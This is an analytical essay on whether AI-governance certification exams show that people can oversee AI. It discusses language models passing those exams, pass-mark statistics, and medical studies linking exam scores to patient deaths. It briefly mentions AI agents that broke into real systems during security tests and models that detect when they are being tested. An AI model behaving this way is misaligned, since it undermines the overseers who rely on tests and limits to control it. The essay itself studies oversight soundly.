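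Marking is less of an obstacle than it was when Rodriguez did his analysis. Mee and colleagues report that when a system built on a language model scored the short answers from their experiment, its average agreement with human markers was 0.98. Those answers were at most 60 characters long, so explanations of a fault would be harder to mark. Students also took longer on questions without options, at 105 seconds each compared with 83 seconds with options. At that rate, an exam as long as the AAIA would have room for about 71 questions instead of 90, and would cover fewer topics.

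### Language models that pass

In *Can We Trust AI to Govern AI?* (August 2025), Witherspoon, Aye and Hao gave ten language models IAPP's official practice exams for the AIGP and three privacy credentials. The models had no notes, search tools or worked examples. The researchers left out one AIGP question that asked candidates to put items in order, leaving 99.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on the AIGP, with 93.9%. The ten models averaged about 89%, higher than on any of the privacy exams. The weakest, Meta's Llama 3 8B, a small model designed to run on modest hardware, scored 72.7%. All ten are now old, and there is little reason to expect current models to do worse.

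It's less clear how many of the ten would have passed. IAPP converts results to a scale that ends at 500 and passes everyone who reaches 300, but it doesn't disclose how many correct answers that takes. Witherspoon and colleagues write in one place that 85% is generally understood to guarantee a pass, and in another that the pass mark is between 66% and 83%. Nine models scored above 83%, though one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, fell just short of 85% with 84 right out of 99. Llama's 72.7% could be a pass or a fail. The practice exam also differs from the real one, although IAPP designed it to show candidates how they might do.

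A system can need oversight and still be good at overseeing others, so the exam could measure the ability to oversee even though a system that needs oversight can pass it. Banks have their best auditors' work checked, and Anthropic used Claude to review millions of transcripts for signs of dangerous behaviour. To show that the exam can't measure this ability, researchers would need to find a model that passes the exam and then fails at the work. Llama 3 8B might be one, since a model that small could easily lose track of a long log, but Witherspoon and colleagues gave it only exam questions.

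A test can be good evidence of a person's skill even if it reveals little about a machine's. People often gain knowledge through experience, so their answers to a question about that knowledge can be a decent sign of skill. For example, someone who can explain football's offside rule in detail has probably watched a lot of football. A language model may have learned the same explanation from text alone.

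The second reading is sound within limits, because it depends on how candidates learned what they know. An overseer who understands drift because a system she ran went wrong has gained both knowledge and skill. One who learned the definition from a study guide last week has gained only the knowledge, much as the model did. The AIGP requires no experience, so it certainly leaves room for the second kind of candidate, while the AAIA's entry rules leave less.

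The planted-fault study that could compare certified and uncertified overseers could also decide between the two readings, if the researchers recorded each person's score on the AIGP practice exam. If higher scorers caught more faults than lower scorers with similar experience, without raising many more false alarms, the exam would be informative about people, however well models do on it. If scores made no difference among people with similar experience, the sceptics' conclusion would be right, at least for those tasks. Including some language models would show whether a score of 90% means the same for a model as for a person. It would also help to compare people who had learned on the job with people who had only studied, because the second reading predicts that a high score means more for those who learned on the job.

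Witherspoon and colleagues accept that the exams don't cover all the work and judgement that the profession requires, and take the scores only as evidence of competence in its foundations. Their conclusion is close to IAPP's weak claim about people. It also means that anyone with access to a model can now get most of those foundations on request.

### What recall is worth beside an AI assistant

Remembering what Article 26 of the AI Act requires matters less if an overseer can ask an assistant. According to Maundrill, ISACA concluded from its own research in 2026 that AI will take over most technical and orchestration tasks, while people concentrate on work that needs context, intuition and communication, including monitoring AI and making final decisions. If so, an exam that mostly rewarded recall would test people on the part of their work they are about to hand over to AI.

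Some things are still worth remembering because people can't look up what they don't know they are missing. An overseer who has never learned that repeated runs of the same prompt may count as a single trial won't think to ask an assistant about it, and will accept 50 successful runs as 50 separate trials. By contrast, she can look up how many months a deployer must keep its logs whenever she needs the number. A closed-book exam is therefore more useful when it concentrates on ideas that prompt people to ask questions than on details they can look up.

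She also needs enough knowledge of her own to catch the assistant's mistakes. The best model in the test by Witherspoon and colleagues got six of the 99 AIGP questions wrong. To improve on that result, an overseer would have to recognise which answers were wrong, because accepting them all would add nothing and overruling them at random would mostly make things worse.

A certifying body could test this directly. Witherspoon and colleagues had each model briefly explain every answer. An examiner could show candidates a set of such answers and explanations, most of them correct, and ask which they would reject and why. Candidates could use an assistant, as they would at work. Williams makes a similar case for lawyers, who increasingly have to verify AI-generated text, and worries that students who skim for key terms will do this badly. The exam would resemble the bar's search for mistakes,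 with language models supplying the drafts.

### Exams taken at home

The same scores point to a security problem with exams that candidates can take at home, such as the AIGP and AAIA. A candidate who consulted a model without the remote supervisor noticing would very probably pass, even if she knew almost nothing. Cutting off her internet connection wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because anyone with a powerful enough computer can download Google's Gemma 3 27B, which scored 90.9% on the practice exam, and run it offline.

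Cheating can weaken a pass as evidence of competence more than its frequency suggests, because cheats pass more often than honest candidates. Suppose 100 people take the exam at home. Five secretly use an AI model and all pass, while 60 of the other 95 pass honestly. About 8% of the new certificate holders (5 of 65) have shown no knowledge of their own. They have also deceived the person responsible for checking on them, which is a reason to doubt their suitability for checking on others.

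Written answers wouldn't solve this, since a language model can write them too. Asking candidates to find planted faults wouldn't solve it either if a model can find them. The certifying bodies could require a test centre, where staff can keep phones and second computers out of the room, but that would make the exam harder to reach for people who live far from one. They could instead keep offering the exam at home and state on each certificate where the holder took it, so that employers could decide how much the difference matters.

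## What a pass says about one person, and for how long

The fifth premise is that the pass mark separates competent candidates from the rest with tolerably few mistakes in either direction. Even on a well-written exam, an honest candidate can pass or fail by luck. Other mistakes depend on where the certifying body sets the mark.

### Luck near the pass mark

The AIGP's 85 scored questions are a sample of the many that IAPP could have asked on the same topics. Suppose a candidate could answer 70% of all those possible questions. On 85 chosen at random she would average 59.5 correct answers, but some sets would suit her better than others. The typical size of this chance variation is the standard error of measurement:

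√(0.70 × 0.30 ÷ 85) ≈ 0.05, or 5 percentage points

About a third of the time, her score would be more than 5 points above or below 70%. The formula doesn't account for IAPP spreading its questions across topics, which should reduce the error slightly, or for tiredness and other day-to-day differences, which should increase it.

If the AIGP's undisclosed pass mark were 60 correct answers out of 85, candidates would have roughly these chances:

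| Share of all possible questions she could answer | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 60% | 3% |
| 65% | 17% |
| 70% | 50% |
| 75% | 86% |
| 80% | 99% |

The exam would sort people well if they were far from the pass mark and badly if they were close to it. Halving the standard error would take four times as many questions, or 340. Someone who guessed every answer would have practically no chance of passing, so a pass rules out complete ignorance of the topics, unless the person cheated.

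Testing specialists often report reliability instead, which is the share of the variation in candidates' scores that comes from real differences between them. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and the standard error is 5, reliability is 1 − 5²/10², or 0.75. In a group whose scores have a standard deviation of only 7 points, the same exam with the same standard error has a reliability of about 0.49, because the candidates are more alike and harder to tell apart. This could easily lower the AAIA's reliability, since everyone who takes it for the certification needs an audit or accounting credential.

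Neither the general candidate handbook from IAPP (2025) nor ISACA's guide to the AAIA gives a reliability figure or a standard error. IAPP illustrates its scoring scale with a fictional exam of 75 questions, in which 50 correct answers earn the passing score of 300 and each further correct answer adds about 8 points. The standard error on such an exam would be about four questions, or 33 points on the scale. A candidate who scored 316 would pass and one who scored 284 would fail, even though the gap between them is no bigger than one standard error.

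IAPP lets candidates who fail try again after seven days. ISACA allows four attempts in twelve months, and candidates must wait 30 days before the second and 90 days before the third and fourth. Someone with a 17% chance of passing each time has a slightly better than even chance of passing at least once in four attempts, even if she learns nothing in between. Most people presumably do study between attempts, so many later passes reflect real improvement. But an employer who sees only the certificate can't tell how many attempts it took.

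### How a panel chooses the mark

Many testing bodies set pass marks with the Angoff method, named after the testing specialist William Angoff. A panel of experts first agrees on a description of a candidate who is only just competent. Each expert then estimates, for every question on the exam, the chance that this candidate would answer it correctly. The sum of one expert's estimates is the number of correct answers that expert expects from the candidate, and the average of these sums across the panel becomes the proposed pass mark. Panels often look at real candidates' results, discuss their largest disagreements and estimate again.

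Three judges and four questions are enough to show the arithmetic:

| Question topic | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What drift is | 90% | 85% | 95% | 90% |
| Why an altered test proves little | 70% | 60% | 80% | 70% |
| What 50 successful trials show | 40% | 30% | 65% | 45% |
| When to suspend a risky system | 80% | 65% | 80% | 75% |
| Expected correct answers | 2.8 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 2.8 |

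The panel's pass mark is 2.8 out of 4, or 70%. On 85 similar questions, that would be 59.5, rounded up to 60. Judge B alone would have set the pass mark at 51, and Judge C at 68. A candidate who could answer 70% of all possible questions would pass about 98% of the time under B's mark and 3% of the time under C's.

One strict or lenient judge matters less on a larger panel. But adding judges doesn't settle what "just competent" means. Judges who all do similar work could agree closely on a narrow idea of the job, as could the people surveyed for a job analysis.

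IAPP's procedure sounds similar. According to its *Certification FAQs*, a board of experts sets the minimum number of correct answers after a trial period and statistical analysis, considering both the exam as a whole and each question. IAPP doesn't name the method or give the experts' estimates. It warns that the passing score of 300 on its scale of 100 to 500 doesn't mean 60%. ISACA's guide doesn't explain how it arrived at a passing score of 450 on its scale of 200 to 800.

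### Why the mark is partly policy

Expert review of the American bar exam still leaves room for choice about where to set the pass mark. For the new version of the exam, The Bar Examiner (2025) describes a panel of more than 80 people from 43 jurisdictions, who trained for two days on what a "minimally qualified candidate" is like. Researchers also modelled how different pass marks would affect pass rates. A second panel reviewed all this alongside policy considerations, and the organisers recommended a range of 610 to 620. Each jurisdiction then picks its own mark.

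States set different passing marks for the same bar exam. For the older version, the National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE) lists marks from 260 in Minnesota and Alabama to 270 in Texas and Massachusetts, with New York at 266. A candidate who scores 265 therefore counts as competent enough in Minnesota but not in New York, on identical questions. Iowa lowered its mark from 266 to 260 in July 2026. For the new version, NCBE's *NextGen UBE Minimum Passing Scores* lists Oregon's mark as 615 for July 2026 only and 620 after that, so the date alone could decide whether someone passes there.

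Neighbouring states' pass marks can also influence the choice. In a 2024 opinion, the Supreme Court of Oklahoma defended a lower pass mark against a dissenter who thought it was dumbing down the exam. The majority reviewed the marks in neighbouring states because a lawyer may want to use one score in several of them. It also noted that the court had adopted its mark of 264 by six votes to three.

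California's choice of a pass mark for its February 2025 bar exam was explicitly about measurement error. After problems disrupted the exam, a testing specialist recommended a pass mark of 560 raw points. The State Bar of California (2025) reported that its examiners' committee preferred 534, two standard errors of measurement lower. A candidate whose true level was 547, one standard error (13 points) from each mark, would have had about a 16% chance of reaching 560 and an 84% chance of reaching 534.

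The higher mark would probably have kept the pass rate close to that of earlier February exams, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lower California February Bar Pass Score Gets Committee Nod (1)* (2025). The state's supreme court adopted the lower mark and a way to estimate scores for missing answers, and a record 55.9% of candidates passed.

The decision is defensible, since it would have been unfair to fail able candidates over an exam that had gone wrong. But it also let through more people who weren't ready, and their clients bear that risk. Any body that certifies AI overseers makes the same trade-off. It will hear from competent candidates who fail, because they have paid a fee and can complain, but it is much less likely to hear from a loan applicant whose case went to an overseer who should have failed.

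### What a pass adds

The useful figure for an employer is the chance that someone who passed is competent. Nobody has measured the rates needed to calculate that chance for AI oversight, so the numbers that follow are invented.

Suppose 1,000 people take an exam and 600 of them are competent overseers. If 85% of the competent people and 40% of the others pass, the 670 who pass include 510 competent people and 160 others. About 76% of those who pass are competent, compared with 60% of everyone who took the exam. The remaining 90 competent people fail.

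The exam has helped, but an employer who relied on it alone would still appoint an unsuitable overseer about one time in four. Other assumptions give very different results:

| | Competent, of 1,000 | Competent who pass | Others who pass | Share of passes who are competent | Competent who fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 600 | 85% | 40% | 76% | 90 |
| Better exam | 600 | 95% | 10% | 93% | 30 |
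| Lower pass mark | 600 | 97% | 75% | 66% | 18 |
| Fewer competent candidates | 200 | 85% | 40% | 35% | 30 |
| More competent candidates | 900 | 85% | 40% | 95% | 135 |

The last two rows use the same exam as the first. If only 200 of the 1,000 people taking it are competent, most of those who pass are not competent. If 900 are competent, nearly all of those who pass are too, but mainly because 90% were competent before the exam screened anyone. The exam raises that share only to 95%, and it fails 135 competent people.

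This is why the AAIA's stricter entry rules matter. If most candidates could already audit systems well, most holders could too, even if the exam were mediocre.

Luck explains only part of the 40%. Other unsuitable candidates would pass because they know the material, even though they don't notice faults at work, and they would pass a longer exam just as often. The proposed study with planted faults could estimate both pass rates if it included people who failed the exam as well as people who passed.

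Published pass rates would help a little in the meantime, because they limit how informative a pass can be. If 60% of candidates are competent and 90% pass, then at most two-thirds of those who pass can be competent (60 ÷ 90), however good the questions are. The Institute of Internal Auditors, whose main credential is one of those that qualify someone for the AAIA, reports pass rates of 44%, 48% and 56% for the three parts of its exam in *Internal audit certification program pass rates*. The candidate documents for the AIGP and the AAIA give no pass rates, and Training Camp, a company that sells exam courses, writes that ISACA doesn't publish them. A very high rate would be a warning, but a low one wouldn't prove that an exam was good, since tossing a coin would also fail half the candidates.

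The available evidence suggests that the fifth premise holds for people well above or well below the pass mark, but only for their knowledge of the topics. It is unknown whether the mark also separates good overseers from poor ones.

### How long a pass stays informative

An AIGP certification lasts two years. IAPP (2025) requires holders who renew to have 20 credits of continuing education, usually one per hour, plus either membership or a $250 fee. They don't have to retake the exam, though they may do so instead of submitting credits. AAIA holders must complete at least 10 hours of continuing education about AI each year and 30 over three years, according to ISACA's *How do I maintain my AAIA?*, and must keep the audit credential that qualified them.

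The AIGP exam changes during that time. In 2023 IAPP expected to review the list of topics every six months, but it now does so once a year. According to IAPP's *Q1 2025 Annual Updates*, 10% to 15% of the exam usually changes with each version. If IAPP replaced questions at random, 19% to 28% of them would be new after two updates. If a holder once scored 80%, has learned and forgotten nothing since, and could only guess among four options on the new questions, she would now score between 65% and 70%, just below the pass mark of 60 out of 85 assumed earlier. This estimate is pessimistic because some new questions cover the same topics as the ones they replace.

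Someone who passed in December 2024 would be due for renewal in December 2026. When she studied for the exam, the AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026. Lawmakers have since postponed those duties to December 2027 or later and weakened the duty on AI literacy. Privacy Analytics' *Data Privacy Frontline Report* (2026) notes that Illinois has passed a law requiring yearly independent audits of powerful AI systems.

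The systems have also changed. Even the next edition of the exam's topic list, IAPP's *AIGP Body of Knowledge and Exam Blueprint* (2025), doesn't mention AI agents. By the end of 2026, overseers had to deal with agents that broke into real computer systems during security tests, and with models that routinely considered whether they were being tested.

Continuing education is supposed to close this gap, but one objection is that it records attendance rather than learning. AIGP holders can earn all 20 credits by attending conferences or webinars. They report events outside IAPP themselves, and Harrisburg University's *CPE Credits* tells its attendees that the credits appear in their accounts immediately. IAPP audits a random selection of holders every month, and ISACA also audits at random, but both ask for documents, and ISACA accepts an attendance roster. ISACA will stop giving credit for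 vendors' sales demonstrations in January 2027, and its *CPE Policy Changes for 2027* says it plans no extra audits.

One change has moved renewal further from the work of overseeing AI. In its first AIGP handbook, IAPP (2024) let holders earn up to seven credits for tasks such as auditing AI systems, testing models and taking part in red-teaming exercises. The 2025 policy lists none of these activities. Holders who earned such credits would at least have looked at a system, though the credits wouldn't have shown that they did the tasks well.

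Attending a webinar can still help a holder keep her knowledge current. Privado's *Europe H1 Regulatory Review* (2026), worth one AIGP credit, covered the AI Act's new deadlines, so a holder who paid attention would have corrected the date she learned in 2024. But an employer can't tell whether a holder paid attention or left the webinar playing in another window. Some American medical boards address this problem by sending certified doctors questions throughout the year.

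Defenders of the exams can also reply that the principles remain valid when models change. Fifty successful trials leave the same uncertainty whichever model produced them, and people trusted automated advice too readily long before language models existed. Someone who understood these things in 2024 doesn't need to relearn them. IAPP removed still-emerging laws from the exam in 2025, apparently to keep its content valid for longer. It expects certification holders to learn about American state AI laws on their own.

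The reply works much better for some topics than for others. About a quarter of the AIGP's scored questions are about laws, standards and frameworks, where a correct answer can suddenly become wrong. Principles last longer, but people have to recognise when they apply. A certificate holder who has never heard that models can detect when they are being tested may not think to ask whether one did. In its 2025 update, IAPP removed a section on unresolved issues and content it considered too technical, which could make such gaps more likely.

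A holder who has spent the two years reviewing logs and evaluations may be far better at oversight than her old score suggests, but her employer would learn that from her work, not from the renewed certificate.

The date on a certificate can also mislead. Someone who passes the AAIA exam has five years to apply for the certification, and ISACA doesn't require continuing education in AI until the calendar year after she receives it. A new certificate could therefore be based on an exam she took five years earlier. She couldn't resolve the doubt by retaking the exam, because ISACA doesn't allow that while she holds the certification. An employer who wants to know how current a holder's knowledge is should ask when she took the exam and what she has worked on since.

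## Whether exam scores predict how doctors perform

The sixth premise is that people who score higher on an exam also do better work. Nobody has direct evidence of this for AI oversight. The largest studies come from medicine, where hospitals record which doctor was in charge of each patient and which patients died.

To get a licence, American doctors must pass the three parts of the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), which consist mostly of multiple-choice questions. They also spend several years in residency, treating patients under supervision. Doctors who trained in internal medicine can then take another multiple-choice exam for certification by the American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM), a private body.

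### Certification scores and deaths in hospital

In *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores*, Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues (2024) studied 6,898 newly trained hospitalists, doctors who look after patients during a hospital stay. The data covered 455,120 stays between 2017 and 2019 by patients on Medicare, the American public insurance that mainly serves older people. Half of the patients were 79 or older. The researchers divided the doctors into quarters by their scores on the American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM) exam and compared their patients' outcomes, adjusting for the patients' characteristics and the doctors' years of experience.

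Patients of doctors with exam scores in the top quarter were 8.0% less likely to die within seven days than patients of doctors in the bottom quarter (95% confidence interval 3.1% to 13.0%). They were also 9.3% less likely to be readmitted to hospital within seven days.

The first figure sounds larger than it is, because 8% is a share of a small risk. About 3.5% of all patients died within seven days:

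3.5% × 8.0% = 0.28%, or about 3 fewer deaths per 1,000 hospital stays

The confidence interval runs from about 1 to 5 deaths per 1,000. At 30 days, the relative difference had shrunk to 3.5%, but 8.8% of patients had died, so the absolute difference was still about 3 deaths per 1,000, and the early advantage seems to have lasted without growing.

A difference of three deaths per 1,000 stays adds up to many deaths across a country's hospitals, but it is almost impossible to see in one doctor's record. The average doctor in the study had 66 of these stays, and about two of those patients died within a week. Over that many stays, the expected difference between a doctor in the top quarter of exam scores and one in the bottom quarter is about 0.2 deaths, so a hospital could not tell the two apart by counting deaths. Gray and colleagues could detect the difference only by pooling thousands of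 doctors. An AI overseer is hard to judge for the same reason when failures are rare.

They also compared doctors within the same hospital, because high scorers might have worked in better hospitals, where fewer patients would have died whoever treated them. The top quarter of scorers asked specialists for advice 2.4% more often, or about one extra consultation in every 40 stays. They may have been better at recognising when they needed help, though a difference that small can't explain much of their better results by itself.

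### What supervisors' ratings missed

Gray and colleagues tested a second predictor on the same doctors. American residency programmes rate every trainee on skills called milestones, from medical knowledge to communication. These ratings come from people who have watched the trainee work, so one would expect them to predict performance better than an exam does.

Neither doctors' overall ratings nor supervisors' ratings of their medical knowledge predicted any of the outcomes. Patients of doctors with high overall ratings died 2.7% more often than patients of doctors with low ratings, but the confidence interval ran from 5.2% less often to 10.6% more often, so the true difference could easily be zero.

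Supervisors notice some of the differences between trainee doctors that patients notice later. *Trainee-Physician Milestones Ratings and Patient Experience Surveys in Early Unsupervised Practice* (Chen, Mylod and colleagues, 2025) matched supervisors' ratings of 1,349 doctors with 87,885 surveys that patients filled in during the doctors' first year of independent work. Doctors rated higher for communication got the best possible overall score from 83.2% of their patients, compared with 79.7% for the others. In surgery, according to Chen and colleagues, one study found no link between ratings and deaths or complications, but two others found some.

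The timing of the ratings may explain part of the disagreement. Gray and colleagues used ratings from the end of residency, when supervisors tend to be lenient because they don't want to hold anyone back. Chen and colleagues chose ratings from six months earlier for that reason. Rating standards probably also differ between programmes, whereas an exam is scored the same way for everyone who takes it.

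Exam scores and supervisors' ratings may measure different things. *USMLE step 1 and step 2 CK as indicators of resident performance*, a review, describes a study of family medicine trainees in which licensing scores predicted later exam scores but did not correlate with milestone ratings. A hospital with both kinds of information would do well to use both. Still, Gray's study gives reason to doubt that a manager's opinion is a better guide than a test. Supervisors had years to observe the doctors in that study, but their final ratings predicted patient deaths less well than a written exam did.

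### Licensing scores in Pennsylvania

*Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?* (Abulela, Jurich and colleagues, 2025) looked at the US medical licensing exam (USMLE) instead. It covered 150,907 patients whom 1,744 doctors treated in 170 Pennsylvania hospitals for a heart attack, heart failure, pneumonia, a stroke or chronic lung disease. About 2.7% died in hospital. Each standard deviation higher in a doctor's average USMLE score was associated with 6% lower odds of a patient dying (odds ratio 0.94, interval 0.89 to 0.99), or about 1.6 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients.

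Comparing this with Gray's result requires putting both on the same scale. If scores follow a normal curve, the average doctor in the top quarter scores about 2.5 standard deviations above the average doctor in the bottom quarter. The Pennsylvania estimate then implies about 14% lower odds of death (1 − 0.94^2.5). This is more than Gray's 8%, but its interval runs from about 2% to 25%, so the two results are compatible.

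The Pennsylvania study, by Abulela and colleagues, used the same data as an earlier study by Norcini and colleagues. In 2024, Norcini and colleagues reported that the odds of death were 5.51% lower for each standard deviation increase in USMLE score. Abulela and colleagues used a better statistical model, which accounts for patients sharing doctors and doctors sharing hospitals. Their results agree with Norcini's, which shows that the finding does not depend on his choice of model. But if the hospital records or the mix of patients in Pennsylvania biased the first result, they would have biased the second as well, so the two papers count as roughly one piece of evidence.

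Using the new model, Abulela and colleagues estimated that differences between doctors accounted for 5% of the variation in patients' risk of dying, and differences between hospitals for 12%. The rest came from differences between patients and from chance. A patient who could choose only the doctor or the hospital would therefore do better to choose the hospital.

The exam score accounts for little even of the 5%. On the model's scale, the variance between doctors was 0.19 both before and after the researchers added the score. The score's coefficient of −0.07 per standard deviation explains about 0.005 of that variance (0.07²), or less than 3%. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.16 between a doctor's score and how her patients fared compared with other doctors' patients. Some of the variation between doctors must reflect sicker patients rather than worse doctors, so the score's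 correlation with actual skill could be higher.

The Sheriff of Sodium's *Journal Club* (2024), a critique from a medical education blog, raises many objections to Norcini's study, most of which also apply to the later analysis. The main one is that the researchers attributed each outcome to a single doctor, although patients also depend on nurses, specialists, and emergency and night staff.

The objection is sound, but if the records credited outcomes to the wrong doctor more or less at random, the measured difference between high and low scorers would be smaller than the true one. The records could create a false effect only if high scorers also tended to work with better colleagues. That is quite possible across 170 hospitals but less likely in Gray's study, which compared doctors within a hospital. Gray's study also covers hospitalists. Norcini and colleagues left out doctors who described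 themselves that way, a strange choice for a study of deaths in hospital.

The Sheriff of Sodium raises an objection that is harder to answer. In the same model, having a female doctor was associated with an odds ratio of 0.82, a much bigger difference than the 0.95 for a standard deviation of exam score. Female doctors may really have had better results. But if unrecorded differences between patients produced part of that association, they could have produced all of the smaller one with exam scores.

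### A test that doctors take with their books open

ABIM now lets certified doctors take its Longitudinal Knowledge Assessment instead of retaking a long exam every ten years. They answer up to 30 questions every quarter and may look things up. They learn immediately whether each answer was right, and ABIM decides after five years whether they have passed.

ABIM (2025) reported on a study of more than 4,000 hospitalists who took part in 2022 and 2023, and more than 260,000 of their patients' hospital stays. Patients whose doctors were in the top quarter of scores were 8% less likely to die within seven days than patients whose doctors were in the bottom quarter, or 4.1 fewer deaths per 1,000 stays. Gray's study found the same relative difference, but it amounts to more deaths here because more of these patients died, about 5% in the first week. Patients of the top-quarter doctors were also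 5% less likely to return to hospital within seven days.

The pattern holds when doctors can consult a reference, which is encouraging. Their scores presumably reflect how well they understood a case and knew what to look for, as well as what they had memorised.

But the researchers compared scores from a doctor's first year on the assessment with how that doctor's patients had fared in the two years before. Sensible Medicine's *Marketing Disguised as Science Embarrasses Everyone Involved* calls this the study's most glaring problem. The study therefore can't show that the assessment makes doctors better, since a test can't improve care that a doctor has already given. The timing matters much less if the question is whether high scorers are better doctors, because knowledge changes slowly and someone who understood heart failure in 2022 probably understood it in 2021. An employer, who wants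 to know about future work, would still prefer a study that compared scores with how patients fared afterward.

Sensible Medicine also calls the result implausible, because specialists and many other people influence whether a very sick patient survives the week. It dismisses the difference of 0.4 percentage points as noise. The study alone doesn't rule that out, since its interval runs from 7.7 fewer deaths per 1,000 to only 0.5 fewer. But Gray and colleagues found a similar difference using another test, with stronger statistical support, so chance alone is unlikely to explain both results. A shared bias still could, because the studies used similar methods and relied on ABIM's scores.

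### Exam marks and sanctions in Britain

British researchers used a different measure of performance, sanctions by the General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates British doctors. The GMC can strike doctors off the register, suspend them, restrict their work or issue a warning. *Fitness to practise sanctions in UK doctors are predicted by poor performance* (Wakeford, Ludka and colleagues, 2018) linked these sanctions to doctors' marks at their first attempt in two sets of exams, one for general practitioners and one for hospital physicians. Doctors take these exams a few years after medical school.

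Averaged over the five exams in the two sets, the odds of a sanction were about 12 times as high for a doctor near the bottom (the 2.5th percentile) as for one near the top (the 97.5th). For the general practitioners' knowledge test, which is mainly multiple choice, the fitted model implies that about 4.1% of doctors near the bottom received a sanction, compared with 0.4% near the top. So even among very low scorers, about 96% had no sanction. If one picked a sanctioned and an unsanctioned doctor at random, the sanctioned one would have the lower mark about 69% of the time, compared with 50% if marks were unrelated to sanctions.

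Both sets also include a clinical exam. General practitioners see 13 patients played by actors while examiners watch. When Wakeford and colleagues put both of the general practitioners' marks into one model, the odds of a sanction differed 9.3-fold between the bottom and top of the clinical exam and 3.3-fold between the bottom and top of the knowledge test. The clinical exam was therefore the stronger predictor, though the knowledge test added information that the clinical exam did not provide.

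One reason may be that the GMC usually acts on complaints, and a doctor who explains things badly will attract complaints even if her diagnoses are right. An exam in which doctors talk to patients is well suited to predicting those complaints. Sanctions are therefore a narrower measure of how well a doctor practises than they seem.

Wakeford and colleagues considered two other explanations for the link. First, the stress of being investigated might have caused the poor marks, but doctors who took the general practitioners' knowledge test at least two years before a sanction had also done badly. Second, the GMC sanctions men and doctors who qualified abroad more often, and exam results differ between such groups. When the researchers compared doctors of the same sex, ethnicity and place of qualification, the average gap in marks between sanctioned and unsanctioned doctors fell from 0.68 to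 0.49 standard deviations, so most of the gap remained.

### The doctors nobody could observe

The American studies leave out people who never passed the licensing exam, because those people can't practise. This weakens the measured correlation between exam scores and performance, an effect called range restriction. Similarly, height is a poor guide to who plays best in professional basketball, because nearly everyone short has already dropped out.

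Suppose the correlation between exam scores and quality of work would be r = 0.40 if every candidate were allowed to practise. Those who pass have more similar scores than the whole group. If u is the standard deviation of their scores divided by that of all candidates, the correlation among those who pass is

r × u ÷ √(1 − r² + r²u²)

With normally distributed scores and a straight-line relationship, this gives:

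| Share of candidates who pass | u | Correlation researchers would measure |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 90% | 0.84 | 0.35 |
| 60% | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| 30% | 0.51 | 0.22 |

Abulela and colleagues argue that, for this reason, their result probably understates the true link. With the same values of u, the 6% reduction in odds would become about 7% per standard deviation of the full range if the exam had kept out the lowest 10% of candidates, and about 9% if it had kept out the lowest 40%.

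The smaller correction is probably more accurate. *The impact of large scale licensing examinations in highly developed countries*, a systematic review (Archer, Lynn and colleagues, 2016), cites evidence that nearly everyone who takes the USMLE eventually passes. Medical schools reject many more people, and no study can show how well those people would have treated patients.

The British data contain an example of the effect. Hospital physicians take two multiple-choice papers and then a clinical exam, and those who fail an early part often go no further. Among the 20,299 doctors who had taken all three parts, marks on the first paper had no link with sanctions after adjusting for the other two marks (an odds ratio of 1.007). Wakeford and colleagues then estimated the missing marks of the doctors who had stopped earlier and ran the model again. This time, the odds of a sanction were 19% lower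 for each standard deviation increase in marks on the first paper. Analyzing only the doctors who took all three parts could therefore hide the first paper's predictive value, although the second result depends on estimated marks.

In one respect, the British study is less affected by range restriction than the American ones. Its candidates already work as doctors, and those who fail can often stay in medicine in another post, so the researchers could see what happened to people on both sides of the pass mark.

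### What the scores stand for

None of these studies shows that knowing the tested material kept patients alive or doctors out of trouble. High scorers might instead do better because of their general ability or diligence. Wakeford and colleagues favour a similar explanation for their own results, because the GMC's decisions are about conduct and trust, which the exams barely test. They suggest that the conscientiousness that makes a doctor study hard also makes her behave well towards patients.

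High scorers may also have had better training. American residency programmes use USMLE scores to choose trainees, so a slightly higher score can lead to a better programme, better teachers and a better first job. The Sheriff of Sodium suspects that grades in organic chemistry, or even the average income where a doctor was born, would predict patient deaths about as well as exam scores do. Gray and colleagues compared doctors within the same hospital, which accounts for differences in where they work but not in their earlier training. To separate the effects of training and knowledge, researchers would need to compare high and low scorers from the same residency programme.

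A hospital that only wants to hire good doctors might not care which explanation is right, because the score is useful under all of them. It would care if candidates could get the same score by drilling practice questions, without the training that normally produces it.

These studies also have ties to the organizations behind the exams. Gray works for ABIM, exam fees paid for Norcini's study, and several of the researchers on both Pennsylvania papers worked for the National Board of Medical Examiners, which helps run the USMLE. The exam bodies have been quick to cite the results in support of their exams. ABIM's *Certification Exam Scores for New Doctors are Associated with Fewer Deaths* (2024) opens with the claim that readers "can draw a straight line" from good exam performance to good patient outcomes. USMLE's *New Study* (2023) presents Norcini's paper as further support for the exam's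 role in licensing.

These interests don't make the results false, and it makes sense for exam bodies to study their own scores. But researchers must decide which patients to include and what to adjust for, and different reasonable choices can produce different results. The Sheriff of Sodium describes an experiment in which 29 teams analysed the same data on football referees and reported odds ratios from 0.89 to 2.93. An odds ratio of 0.94 is close enough to 1 that other choices might remove the effect. Abulela and colleagues did not make their data available, and outsiders can't get every doctor's scores. Until an exam body shares the scores with an independent team, it is prudent to assume that the true effect is somewhat smaller than the published one.

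### The pass mark and the effect of the exam itself

Even a perfectly reliable link between exam scores and patient deaths would not show that a pass mark is in the right place. Gray and colleagues compared doctors in the top quarter of scores with those in the bottom quarter, and that difference would be the same wherever ABIM set the pass mark.

The British results suggest that there may be no natural place to set a pass mark. Wakeford and colleagues plotted the log odds of a sanction against exam marks and found a straight line across the whole range, with no break at the pass mark. A few more marks went with lower odds of a sanction for weak and strong candidates alike. The researchers conclude that a pass mark is mainly an administrative convenience and that lowering one would lead to more sanctions.

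ABIM's continuous assessment appears to show the opposite, but the intervals are too wide to settle it. Compared with the bottom quarter of doctors, the top quarter had 4.1 fewer deaths per 1,000, the second 3.8 fewer and the third 3.9 fewer. If only the bottom quarter really does worse, that would be a good argument for a pass mark somewhere near the 25th percentile. But the results also fit a steady fall in deaths as scores rise. A straight line from the bottom quarter to the top would give differences of about 2.6 and 1.5 for the two middle groups, and both fall inside the intervals.

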